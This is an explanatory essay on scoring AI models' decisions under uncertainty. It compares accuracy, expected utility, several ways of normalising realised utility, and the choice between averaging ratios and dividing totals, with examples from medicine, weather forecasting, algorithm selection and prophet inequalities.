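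Chiocchia and colleagues found a real case in a comparison of how many patients died under nine treatments for high blood pressure, one of them a placebo. Only one trial had tested "conventional therapy", and the estimate of its effect was so imprecise that the therapy could have cut the risk of death by almost 80% or more than tripled it. It ranked first by the probability of being best but tied for third by estimated effect. When the researchers replaced its uncertainty with a very small invented value and left the estimate alone, it fell to third by the probability of being best.

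Several guides to the method warn against relying on this ranking. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* advises against using the ranking alone because it can favour treatments with little evidence. *Degree irregularity and rank probability bias in network meta-analysis* (2020) found in simulations that the estimated probabilities are too high for the treatments that appear in the fewest studies.

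Salanti and colleagues think that much of this criticism is misplaced. They argue that the ranking correctly shows which treatment is most likely to have the best average effect, and that the real mistake is failing to decide which question to ask. But in a later article, *The complexity underlying treatment rankings* (2022), Chiocchia, White and Salanti say they don't think this is the relevant question for patients. Similarly, accuracy is a sound measure of how often a model picks the action that turns out best, but a poor measure of how good its advice is for someone who bears the consequences.

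Ranking by probability of being best and ranking by estimated effect usually agree fairly well. Across the 232 studies, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.9, where 1 means identical order. They agreed less when the estimates were imprecise or when some were much less precise than others.

Epstein (2019), in *Beyond the cost‐effectiveness acceptability curve*, compared seven options for varicose veins by net benefit, the money value of the health gained minus the cost. At £20,000 per year of healthy life, one treatment had both the highest average net benefit and the highest probability of being best, at 54%. The treatment with the second-highest average was best in only 4% of simulations, while the one with the fourth-highest was best in 33%. Above £65,000 per year, that fourth-ranked treatment became the most likely to be best, although the original winner still had the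 highest average.

The uncertainty in these studies differs from a farmer's uncertainty about the weather. More trials would narrow the range of plausible effects for a drug, but next year's rain will stay hard to predict however many records the farmer collects. Expected accuracy treats both kinds of uncertainty alike, because it depends only on how probable each outcome is given the evidence. A model could therefore raise its accuracy by favouring either a poorly documented crop or a volatile one, if the crop's average payoff was close to the best.

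### When accuracy and expected utility favour the same option

The two criteria agree whenever the option most likely to turn out best also has the highest expected utility. With two options, expected utility favours $a$ if the mean of $U(a) - U(b)$ is positive, and accuracy favours $a$ if this difference is positive more often than negative. If the difference is distributed symmetrically around its mean, the criteria agree.

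Rücker and Schwarzer (2015), in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, work this out for two treatments whose uncertain effects follow independent normal distributions (bell curves), with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$:

$$P(A > B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right).$$

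Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which exceeds one half exactly when the number in brackets is positive. The treatment with the higher mean is therefore always more likely to be better, whatever the variances. In their example, A has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 4, B has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and A is better with a probability of 59%. The insurance example also has only two options, but the difference between their outcomes is far from symmetric. Buying insurance leaves the buyer 15 worse off 98% of the time and 985 better off 2% of the time, so the buyer gains 5 on average but usually loses.

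With three or more options, symmetry does not guarantee that the option with the highest average utility is at least as likely as any other to be best, as Salanti and colleagues' three drugs show. The guarantee does hold if each option's utility is its own average plus a random error, with the errors independent and drawn from the same distribution. Suppose $a$ has a higher average than $b$. In any case where $b$ is best, swapping their errors would make $a$ best instead, and the swapped case is equally probable. So $a$ is at least as likely as $b$ to be best. The argument still holds if the same amount is added to every option's utility, as when a good year raises all farm incomes equally.

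DeLLMa's tasks do not clearly meet either condition. Only 21 of the 120 problems in each task are choices between two options. In the larger sets, the errors would need a similar spread, but a 10% change in revenue is worth $1,112 an acre for grapefruit and $464 for apples. The difference is probably greater in the Stocks task, where the options include both single companies such as GameStop and a fund that invests across the market. Accuracy and expected utility may still have favoured the same option in many of these problems, but checking would require outcome probabilities, which the tasks don't supply.

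## How should realised utility be normalised?

Unlike accuracy, realised utility gives partial credit for a good second choice. An evaluator can average it directly if every problem in a test uses the same unit and belongs to the same decision-maker. But many tests mix problems whose payoffs differ in scale. The payoffs of DeLLMa's fruits differ by thousands of dollars an acre, while a month's gain on $10,000 of shares may be a few hundred dollars. The fruit problems would largely determine a plain average over both tasks.

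Atari video games pose the same difficulty, because each game counts points in its own way. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduces a platform for testing AI agents on these games, gives a general formula for rescaling a score $u$:

$$z = \frac{u - r_0}{r_1 - r_0}.$$

A result equal to $r_0$ scores 0, and a result equal to $r_1$ scores 1. For decision problems, $r_1$ is normally the utility of the best option, and the main disagreement is over $r_0$. The choice makes a large difference. For the farmer with three crops, in a dry year when rice earned 20, maize 60 and sorghum 70, the common formulas give:

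| Formula | What scores 0 | Rice | Maize | Sorghum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the maximum | A utility of zero | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Min-max | The worst option | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Gain over a random pick | The average option | −1.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Gain over always planting maize | Maize | −4 | 0 | 1 |

Rescaling also removes information about how much was at stake, whichever formula the evaluator uses. A model that gets $90 when it could have had $100 receives the same score as one that gets $90,000 when it could have had $100,000.

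### Division by the maximum

Liu and colleagues divided realised utility by the maximum, which is the simplest formula and is easy to explain to a user: the model's choice earned 86% of what the best choice would have earned. But the percentage depends on where the evaluator puts zero on the utility scale.

Suppose a trader with $10,000 picks a share that returns 2% in a month when the best share returned 10%. The pick scores 0.20 when measured by gains ($200 out of a possible $1,000) and 0.93 when measured by final wealth ($10,200 out of a possible $11,000). A reader who sees a normalised utility of 0.93 on a stock task therefore can't tell whether the model chose well without knowing which measure the evaluator used.

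The formula rewards worse picks when every option loses money. If the best share returns −2% and the pick returns −6%, the pick scores 3, compared with 1 for the best share, and a worse pick would score even higher. If the best share gains only 0.1%, the same pick scores −60, which contributes −0.5 to an average over 120 problems. If the best share returns 0%, the score is undefined. This would happen most of the time in the earlier insurance example, because going without insurance costs nothing in the 98% of cases with no loss.

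Final wealth avoids these problems, since a shareholder can't end up with less than nothing. But it puts nearly all scores in a narrow band near 1. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes this effect in tests of AI agents: ratios differ much more in an environment with scores between 0 and 1 than in one with scores between 1,000 and 1,001. A score halfway up the first range is 0.5 times the top score, while a score halfway up the second is 0.9995 times the top score.

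Costs have a similar effect on farm decisions. A crop with revenue of $8,000 scores 0.80 if the best crop's revenue is $10,000. If each crop costs $7,000 to grow, the profits are $1,000 and $3,000, and the score falls to 0.33, although the farmer still earns $2,000 less than with the best crop. DeLLMa's Agriculture task ignores costs, which raises its scores. On the figures the models saw, a random pick from all seven fruits would score 75%. If every fruit cost $4,000 an acre to grow (an invented figure), that would fall to 61%. Real costs also differ between fruits, which could change the best choice as well as the ratios.

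Dividing by another single number doesn't help. *The Arcade Learning Environment* considers dividing an agent's score by the score of a random agent. In the game *Freeway*, the random agent scores close to zero, so agents with 10 to 20 points get normalised scores in the thousands. In *Asteroids*, no learning agent gets a normalised score above 1.

### Utility has no natural zero

These failures all stem from how decision theorists define utility. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a person's utilities from their choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find out how much better Bangkok is than Amsterdam, we offer the traveller a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between the other two cities,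 and adjust the odds until the traveller has no preference. If the lottery then gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

The traveller's choices don't fix the two ends of the scale. If Amsterdam is at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75, but if Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and it describes the same preferences equally well. In general, replacing $u$ with $\alpha u + \beta$ preserves the preferences for any positive $\alpha$.

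Dividing by the maximum gives Bangkok 0.75 on the first scale and 0.80 on the second, and gives Amsterdam 0 and 0.20. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. Bangkok's advantage over Amsterdam is 0.75 out of 1 on the first and 3 out of 4 on the second. Similarly, a temperature rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 in either Celsius or Fahrenheit, but 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

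Division is therefore meaningful only if the task has a natural zero. Some tasks do. For example, if a charity is choosing a route for a food convoy and no food will arrive any other way, delivering half as many tonnes gives the recipients half as much food. Money usually has several possible zeros, such as zero revenue, zero profit and zero wealth, so the evaluator has to choose one and report the choice. Even then, a score of 0.80 means 80% of the money, which is 80% of the utility only if every dollar matters equally to the user and having none of that money has zero utility.

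Top-choice accuracy is the only score that uses just the values of the pick and the best option and works on any scale, and it gives no partial credit. Suppose the pick is worth 90 and the best option 100. Changing the zero and the unit can turn these values into 1 and 100. A score that is the same on every scale must therefore be the same for a near miss and a terrible choice, so it can depend only on whether the pick was the best. To give partial credit, a formula needs a third value, which can be a natural zero, the worst option or a baseline.

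According to the encyclopedia, a second limit on utilities is that they can't be compared between people without further assumptions. Two travellers may make the same choices between the three cities even though one dreams of going to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. Rescaling each traveller's utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives their problems equal weight, but their choices don't show that they stand to gain equally.

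### Min-max

The min-max formula takes the worst option as its zero:

$$\frac{u - \min}{\max - \min}.$$

Here min and max are the lowest and highest utilities among the options. A constant added to every utility cancels out in the differences, and a positive constant that multiplies every utility cancels out in the division. Gains and final wealth now give the same score, and so do revenue and profit if all options cost the same. The result always lies between 0 and 1, even in a month when every share falls.

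The drawback of min-max normalisation is that the score depends on the worst option, which may be irrelevant to the decision. Suppose the options are worth 100, 90 and 80, and the model picks the one worth 90. It scores 0.5. If we add a fourth option worth nothing, the same pick scores 0.9. If the fourth option would instead lose 900, the pick scores 0.99. A benchmark designer could therefore raise every competent model's score by adding options that no model would choose. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.9 in all three cases, because it uses only the values of the chosen option and the best one.

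With only two options, min-max normalisation removes the partial credit that was the reason for using utilities. The better option scores 1 and the worse scores 0, however close their utilities are. *The Arcade Learning Environment* notes the same problem when comparing two agents. On the 21 DeLLMa problems with two options, min-max normalised utility would equal the accuracy score.

In the insurance example, min-max turns both the usual difference of 15 between the two options and the rare difference of 985 into 1. Never buying insurance therefore scores 0.98 on average and always buying it scores 0.02, the same as on accuracy, although buying it is cheaper in the long run. This happens because min-max divides by a number that depends on the outcome. Any formula that does this for each problem, including division by the maximum, can favour an option that doesn't have the highest expected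 utility.

### Gain over a baseline

An evaluator can also measure how much a model improves on some simple way of choosing:

$$\frac{u - \text{baseline}}{\max - \text{baseline}}.$$

A pick that does exactly as well as the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Like min-max, the formula gives the same result on any utility scale, as long as the baseline's utility is measured on the same scale.

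One possible baseline is a random pick, whose expected utility is the average over the options. This sets the chance level to zero in every problem, so a reader can see whether a model beat chance. With $n$ options, the lowest possible score is $-(n-1)$, which occurs when every option except the one picked ties for best. This limit is −2 for the farmer's three crops and −6 for DeLLMa's seven fruits.

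Irrelevant options still affect the score under a random baseline, because they change the average. When the options are worth 100, 90 and 80, picking 90 matches the average and scores 0. Adding the worthless fourth option lowers the average to 67.5, so the same pick scores 0.69 and the model gets credit for avoiding an absurd option.

Alternatively, the baseline can be a fixed policy, such as always buying the stock-market fund SPY or always planting the fruit with the highest revenue last year. Comparing against a fixed policy is often more useful, since few farmers choose crops at random but many could follow a simple rule. Adding absurd options also doesn't affect this baseline unless it changes the rule's choice.

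Holding cash is another natural baseline for the trader, and it gives the same score as dividing gains. The share that returned 2% scores 0.20 because it obtained a fifth of the available improvement over cash. But this baseline fails in the same way in a falling market, where cash returns more than every share and the denominator becomes negative. To prevent this, the baseline should choose from the same options as the model, so that it can't do better than the best option. If it equals the best option, the denominator is zero and the score for that problem is undefined.

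Weather forecasters and computer scientists both deal with this by adding up results before dividing.

### The value of a weather forecast

Meteorologists use a measure called relative economic value, which is a gain over a baseline. *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998), a technical memorandum from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, is about this measure, as is a 2000 journal article with the same title. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson explains the measure with a user who can pay a cost $C$ to avoid a loss $L$ from bad weather, for example by gritting a road before it freezes.

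Someone with no forecast, who knows only how often the bad weather happens, should either always pay for protection or never do so, whichever is cheaper on average. Call the average expense of this better policy $E_{\text{climate}}$. Someone with perfect forecasts would pay only when bad weather was coming, at an average expense of $E_{\text{perfect}}$. If following the real forecast costs $E_{\text{forecast}}$ on average, its relative value is

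$$V = \frac{E_{\text{climate}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{climate}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

In the insurance example, the baseline is to insure every time, which costs 15. Never insuring costs 20 on average, and perfect foresight would cost 2% of 15, or 0.30. Never insuring therefore has a value of (15 − 20)/(15 − 0.30), or −0.34, although it is 98% accurate.

Suppose a buyer has a warning system that catches 80% of losses but also gives a false alarm on 10% of occasions without a loss. Buying insurance only after a warning costs 5.71 on average: 1.71 in premiums and 4 in losses the system misses. This policy has a value of 0.63, which means it obtains almost two thirds of the possible saving. Its accuracy is 90%, which is lower than the accuracy of never insuring.

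The value of a forecast also depends on who uses it. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in 24 hours, across the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast gave up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts to users whose cost of protection was about 0.3 of the possible loss. Users for whom this ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. Studies of real users have often found low ratios, including 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists and 0.125 for winter road gritting. A language model's normalised score also depends on the utilities the evaluator assumed, and users with different costs might find the same advice worthless.

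Richardson also shows that the formula still works if utilities replace expenses. It can then account for users who dislike risk, who would pay for protection at a lower probability of bad weather than users who care only about the average expense.

### The gap between the best single program and the best choice

Algorithm selection is even closer to the task of picking one option from a list. Researchers have many programs for hard problems such as scheduling and route planning, and a program that is fast on one case may get stuck on another. A selector looks at each case and picks a program to run. The single best solver is the program that performs best overall when used on every case. The virtual best solver is an imaginary selector that always picks the best program for each case, which is equivalent to always choosing the best action in hindsight.

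Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, describe two contests that scored selectors by the share of the gap between these two that was still left:

$$\frac{m_{\text{selector}} - m_{\text{virtual best}}}{m_{\text{single best}} - m_{\text{virtual best}}},$$

where $m$ is a total cost, such as running time, over all the cases in a collection. Perfect selection scores 0 and always using the single best program scores 1. (Subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the gap closed, which is the gain over a baseline again.) The 2015 winner left 37% of the gap and the 2017 winner 38%. The bottom two entries in 2017 scored 2.10 and 2.51, so on average their users would have done better to pick one program and stick with it. A survey from the same year, *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), reports that leading selectors had closed between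 25% and 96% of the gap on different kinds of problem.

Lindauer and colleagues did not treat selection as an ordinary classification task with right and wrong answers, because choosing the best program matters far more when all the others fail than when all of them perform about equally. Measuring the gap by total cost gives more weight to the cases where the choice matters.

The formula can work poorly when the baseline is already nearly perfect. *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* (Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a comparison of six selectors on 15 collections of problems. In one collection, the single best program solved 99.65% of the cases that the virtual best solver could. A selector based on random forests, a standard machine-learning method, still solved more than 90% of the cases there, but its share of the gap closed was −19.16. Its total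 was −18.14 over all 15 collections and would have been 1.01 without that one. Amadini and colleagues calculate that it would need perfect results on about 20 other collections to make up for that score.

They also tried dividing the virtual best solver's running time on each case by the selector's. Running time has a natural zero, and this ratio always lies between 0 and 1. The random-forest selector averaged 0.30, still the lowest of the six, but no single collection could ruin its score. The order at the top also changed, with a selector called ASAP coming first by share of the gap closed but third by the ratio of times.

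An evaluator who uses a fixed policy as a baseline also has to decide which data to use to choose it. Amadini and colleagues report that the 2015 contest picked the single best program using all the cases, including the test cases. The 2017 contest first used the test cases alone and later switched to the training cases. Picking the baseline on test cases gives it the benefit of hindsight, which makes it harder to beat. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, similarly warns that forecast users have to set the threshold for acting from past experience, so the value they obtain may fall short of what the best threshold would have given.

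*Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) still uses the gap to evaluate a selector, which chooses among algorithms for finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. With a ten-second time budget, the selector closed 73% of the gap in average cost.

The top of the scale can also be uncertain, because the best possible answer to a hard optimisation problem may be unknown. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), which tests language models on such problems, uses the best score reached by any method in the comparison, including 64 attempts by the untrained base model. A score of 1 then means only that no tested method did better, and a method's score can fall when a stronger one is added. *The Arcade Learning Environment* has an extreme example in the game *Venture*, where one agent scored 1.0 on a scale set by the agents' own results, although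 none of them came close to a human player. DeLLMa avoids this uncertainty because its lists of fruits and stocks are short enough to evaluate every option.

### Regret divided by the spread of the options

Regret can be normalised as well, by dividing it by the difference between the best and worst options:

$$\frac{\max - u}{\max - \min}.$$

This is 1 minus the min-max score, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses, but 0 is the best result. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) applies the formula to the question of when a language model should rely on a partner who makes mistakes. Its 324 scenarios come from 74 basic designs and cover 23 kinds of collaboration. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check a partner's work, give help or take over.

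In one scenario, the model can delegate each of three jobs to a partner of unknown reliability or pay for a backup that guarantees success. Failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12, and backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. Delegating the first job shows how good the partner is at that kind of work, which helps the model decide what to do about the third job. Using a backup reveals nothing about the partner. The prompt states all the probabilities, so Chu and Huang can calculate each action's expected cost across all three jobs, assuming the model chooses optimally afterwards. That total is 6.63 for delegating the first job and 7.54 for using the backup.

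They compare expected costs, so their regret, like that of Sun and colleagues, is measured against the evidence-best action and isn't affected by luck. The spread is also known before the outcome. Within each decision, the action with the lowest expected cost therefore always has the lowest normalised regret. Hindsight min-max could not guarantee this in the insurance example.

Chu and Huang tested seven models. They measured accuracy as the share of decisions in which a model chose an evidence-best action, weighting the 74 designs equally.

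| Model | Accuracy | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0.22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 3.72% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 2.96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 1.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 6.68% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 5.19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 7.99% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly best on both measures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came fourth on accuracy but second on regret. This could be because its mistakes lost unusually little utility, or because many of its errors were answers the scoring program couldn't read. The program recorded each unreadable answer as an error and ended the scenario, but it had no chosen action from which to calculate regret. Unreadable answers kept DeepSeek from reaching 82 later decisions, and each can rule out at most two, so they must account for at least 41 of its 77 errors. Gemini and GPT-6 Luna also swap places between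 the two measures. Neither had this formatting problem, but their confidence intervals overlap on both measures.

Accuracy counts each mistake as one error, however much it raises the expected total cost. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later costs by only 0.046 on average, which raised the expected total from 10.009 to 10.262. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made a larger mistake when choosing between two advisers' routes. They reserved both, which was slightly cheaper at first but gave them less information about which adviser to trust. Their expected total was 9.282, when 8.681 was possible.

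Dividing by the spread hides some of these differences again. In the scenario with three jobs, the last decision has only two options. After the partner succeeds on the first job, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 3.18, so paying 3.50 for a backup wastes 0.32. After a failure on the first job, delegating has an expected cost of 5.88, so choosing it over the backup wastes 2.38. Both mistakes have a normalised regret of 100%, although the second wastes more than seven times as much. The decisions in the benchmark have about four options on average, so most allow partial credit, but the size of that credit depends on the most expensive option. A regret of 7.99% may look small partly because some of the available actions were very bad. Reporting the average regret of a random pick would help readers judge how small it is.

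### The formulas compared

In the table below, "shift" means adding the same amount to every option's utility, and "stretch" means multiplying every utility by the same positive number. The mean is the average utility of the options. The third column gives examples for the farmer's dry year. Unlike accuracy, the scores from these formulas all change if an evaluator replaces incomes with their logarithms.

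| Formula | Unchanged by | Expected score of a random pick | Undefined when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the maximum | Stretch only | mean/max (0.71) | The best option is worth 0; if it is worth less than 0, worse picks score higher |
| Min-max | Shift and stretch | (mean − min)/(max − min) (0.60); always 0.5 with two unequal options | All options tie |
| Gain over a random pick | Shift and stretch | 0 | All options tie |
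| Gain over a fixed policy | Shift and stretch | (mean − baseline)/(max − baseline) (−1 if the policy is to plant maize) | The policy's choice is itself the best |
| Regret divided by spread | Shift and stretch | (max − mean)/(max − min) (0.40) | All options tie |

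## Should one average the ratios or divide the totals?

Dividing the utility of a pick by that of the best option gives a score for one problem. A test contains many problems, and an evaluator can combine them in two ways. Let $u_i$ be the realised utility of the model's pick in problem $i$, and $m_i$ that of the hindsight-best action. The mean of ratios divides first and then averages, while the ratio of totals adds up first and then divides:

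$$\text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{u_i}{m_i}, \qquad \text{ratio of totals} = \frac{\sum_i u_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Suppose a farmer asks two models about a small field, where the best crop earns $1,000, and a large one, where the best crop earns $100,000.

| | Small field | Large field | Mean of ratios | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | $1,000 | $50,000 | 0.75 | 0.505 |
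| Model Y | $500 | $100,000 | 0.75 | 0.995 |

The models tie on the mean of ratios, although the farmer would earn almost twice as much by following model Y. The ratio of totals is also an average of the per-problem ratios, but it weights each one by the value of the best option:

$$\frac{\sum_i u_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{u_i}{m_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}.$$

Dividing the totals gives the large field a weight of 0.99, whereas averaging the ratios gives each field a weight of 0.5. The two methods give the same result if the best option is worth the same in every problem, or if the model obtains the same share of the best option's value in every problem.

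For DeLLMa's fruit problems, the two methods probably give similar scores. If every fruit had earned what it did the year before, the best option in each problem would have been worth between $6,283 and $11,119 an acre, so dividing the totals would not have given any problem twice the weight of another. The difference could be larger for stocks if the evaluator measures gains, because the best gain in a set may be very small.

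### Which average do evaluators use?

Evaluators use both methods. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) tests algorithms that language models wrote for revenue-maximisation problems. It expresses each algorithm's revenue as a percentage of the best benchmark method's revenue on the same problem, then averages the percentages. On one family of 971 problems, the algorithms from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 came within 0.1% of the best method every time, so averaging the ratios and dividing the totals would give nearly the same score there.

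Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *$R^3$-Bench*, average before dividing. They give a model six problems and one shared computation budget, and estimate how many it could have solved by allocating the budget better. Their "gap ratio" is the difference between the average estimate and the model's average score, divided by the average estimate. *CaVE* (2023), which is about learning to make predictions for optimisation, similarly divides total regret by the total value of the best solutions and calls the result "normalized regret". With positive utilities, this is 1 minus the ratio of totals.

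Some researchers reject averaging ratios. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) calls averaging normalised quantities "always wrong", and points out that no shopkeeper would average two discounts to price two items. If a $10 item is 50% off and a $100 item is 10% off, the average discount is 30%, but the customer saves $15 out of $110, or about 14%.

That objection is decisive if the reader wants to know what share of the available money a model obtained. But the mean of ratios is the correct measure of the average share it obtained per problem. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), on measuring computer performance, more usefully recommends choosing a mean according to the property one wants to report.

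### A chooser who competes with a prophet

When the outcome of a decision is uncertain, expectations replace the sums, giving the expected ratio, $E[u/m]$, and the ratio of expectations, $E[u]/E[m]$. Over many independent repetitions of the decision, the mean of ratios approaches the first and the ratio of totals approaches the second. For the farmer with three crops, maize scores 0.82 on both, rice scores 0.71 on the first and 0.77 on the second, and sorghum scores 0.70 and 0.66. Both measures rank the crops in the same order here, but their rankings can differ in other decisions.

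Mathematicians have studied both quantities in work on prophet inequalities. In the basic problem, values arrive one by one, and a chooser may keep only one. The chooser knows the probability distribution of each value in advance, but sees the value only when it arrives, and must then take it or lose it for good. The chooser competes with a prophet who knows all the values beforehand and always takes the largest, which is the best action in hindsight.

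Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston, and later Ester Samuel-Cahn, showed that the chooser can always get at least half of what the prophet gets on average, and that no rule can guarantee more. Accepting the first value above half of the prophet's average guarantees this half. *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time* (Kehne and Kesselheim, 2025) describes a version in which all the values come independently from the same distribution. The best possible guarantee in that version is about 0.745 of the prophet's average if the chooser knows the distribution, and 1/e, or about 0.37, if the chooser does not.

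These guarantees are all ratios of expectations. *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio* (Ezra, Leonardi and colleagues, 2025) compares the ratio of expectations with the expected ratio and with the probability of selecting the maximum, which equals expected top-choice accuracy.

### A safe box and a risky box

One of their examples has a safe box that always contains 1 and a risky box that contains $(1+2\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise nothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the risky box contains 12 one time in ten. If the safe box comes first, the chooser must accept or reject it before opening the risky one, so this is the same as choosing once between two options.

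The risky box is worth 1.2 on average. The prophet gets 12 when the risky box holds it and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.1.

| Pick | Expected utility | Probability of being best | Expected ratio | Ratio of expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe box | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/12 = 0.908 | 1/2.1 = 0.476 |
| Risky box | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.100 | 1.2/2.1 = 0.571 |

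The ratio of expectations is higher for the risky box. It always ranks choices the same way as expected utility, because the prophet's average of 2.1 is the same whichever box the chooser picks. The expected ratio is much higher for the safe box, which matches the ranking by accuracy and reverses the ranking by expected utility.

This happens because the expected ratio values a unit of utility less when the best option is worth more. Missing the safe box's 1 unit when the risky box is empty costs a full point. Missing 11 units when the risky box pays costs only 0.92 of a point. In symbols, the expected ratio of option $a$ is

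$$E\!\left[\frac{u}{m}\right] = \sum_s \frac{P(s)}{m(s)}\,U(a,s),$$

where $m(s)$ is the utility of the best option in state $s$. This is the formula for expected utility with each probability divided by $m(s)$. If we rescale these altered probabilities to add up to 1, the chance that the risky box pays falls from 10% to 0.9%. The mean of ratios therefore rewards a model for choosing as if the prize were about eleven times rarer than it is.

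In another of their examples, the two measures disagree much more. The safe box again contains 1, while the risky one contains $1/\varepsilon^2$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$ otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the risky box contains either 100 or 0.01, and on average it is worth about ten times as much as the safe one. Yet the expected ratio is higher for the safe box (0.901 against 0.109), while the ratio of expectations is higher for the risky box (0.918 against 0.092). As $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, the safe box's expected ratio approaches 1 and its ratio of expectations approaches 0.

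However, the expected ratio doesn't always rank options the same way accuracy does. In the earlier coin-flip example, the safe option A is never the best, but its expected ratio is 50/90, or 0.56, compared with 0.50 for B and C. The best option is worth 90 whichever way the coin lands, so dividing by it scales the utilities in both outcomes equally. The expected ratio and expected utility can rank options differently only when the value of the best option depends on the outcome.

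### What the theorems prove

For a chooser who keeps one value, Ezra and colleagues prove that the best guarantee for the expected ratio is 1/e, the same as the best guarantee for the probability of selecting the maximum. The expected ratio can't be lower than that probability, because the ratio is 1 whenever the chooser takes the largest value. To show that the guarantee is no higher, they construct a case in which the possible values are 1, $M$, $M^2$ and so on, for some very large $M$. Any choice other than the largest value then gives a ratio close to 0, so the expected ratio is almost equal to the probability of selecting the maximum.

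The two measures therefore give equivalent guarantees under the worst possible distributions, but can differ greatly on a given problem. For example, maize is never the farmer's best crop in hindsight, but its expected ratio is 0.82.

Other theorems cover choosers who may keep several values, under any constraint where an allowed selection stays allowed after items are removed, such as a limit on total weight. The best guaranteed expected ratio is then at least 1/12 of the best guaranteed ratio of expectations, and the best guaranteed ratio of expectations is at least 1/68 of the best guaranteed expected ratio.

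For a particular constraint and set of distributions, only one of these bounds holds. The best achievable ratio of expectations is still at least 1/68 of the best achievable expected ratio, but the best expected ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero while the best ratio of expectations stays above a fixed level.

An evaluator can't use these theorems to convert one average into the other, because they compare the best rule for one measure with the best rule for the other, and the two rules may differ. A model that always picks the safe box can score 0.901 on one measure and 0.092 on the other.

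### The case for the mean of ratios

Ezra and colleagues favour the expected ratio because it gives some assurance about each occasion as well as about the long run. They prove that a chooser with an expected ratio of $\alpha$ has at least an $\alpha/2$ chance of getting at least $\alpha/2$ of the best available value.

Similar reasoning applies to a finished test. If the mean of ratios is 0.90, the model must have obtained at least half of the best option's value in at least 80% of the problems, because with more than 20% below half, the mean could not reach 0.90 even if every other pick were perfect. A ratio of totals does not guarantee this. The risky box in the first example has a ratio of expectations of 0.571, even though it pays nothing nine times out of ten.

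In an earlier version of the paper, Ezra and colleagues describe a marketplace that allocates limited resources to different customers every day. Customers who come on a bad day gain nothing from a high total for the year, so they have reason to want a good share of the possible value on each day. The same is true of people who consult a language model once. If one of them runs a farm a thousand times larger than another's, the ratio of totals mostly measures how well the model advised the larger farm.

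Unlike accuracy, the expected ratio also remains useful when a decision has many parts. Suppose the chooser takes one box from each of ten pairs. One box in each pair contains 1, and the other is equally likely to contain 0 or 2. No rule has more than a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the better box in every pair, but always taking the sure box gives an expected ratio of at least 2/3.

### The case for the ratio of totals

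If one decision-maker bears all the consequences, total utility matters most. Over 1,000 choices between the safe box and the first risky box, always picking the safe one earns 1,000, while always picking the risky one earns 1,200 on average. Every model faces the same best options, so the ratio of totals ranks models by the total utility they obtained.

The utilities should already reflect a cautious person's preference for the safe box. If the numbers in the boxes are dollars and the user dislikes risk, the evaluator should convert them to utilities before computing either average. The expected ratio is then not needed to capture risk aversion, which is partly how the earlier version of the paper presents it.

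An example in that version's appendix shows why the expected ratio is a poor substitute for this step. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the user can choose a sure $1, a 10% chance of $100, or a 1% chance of $20,000, and gets no benefit from money beyond $200. The expected utilities are 1, 10 and 2, so the user should take the 10% chance of $100. In dollars, the ratio of expectations is highest for the $20,000 gamble, and the expected ratio is highest for the sure dollar. In utilities, the ratio of expectations is highest for the correct option, but the expected ratio is still highest for the sure dollar.

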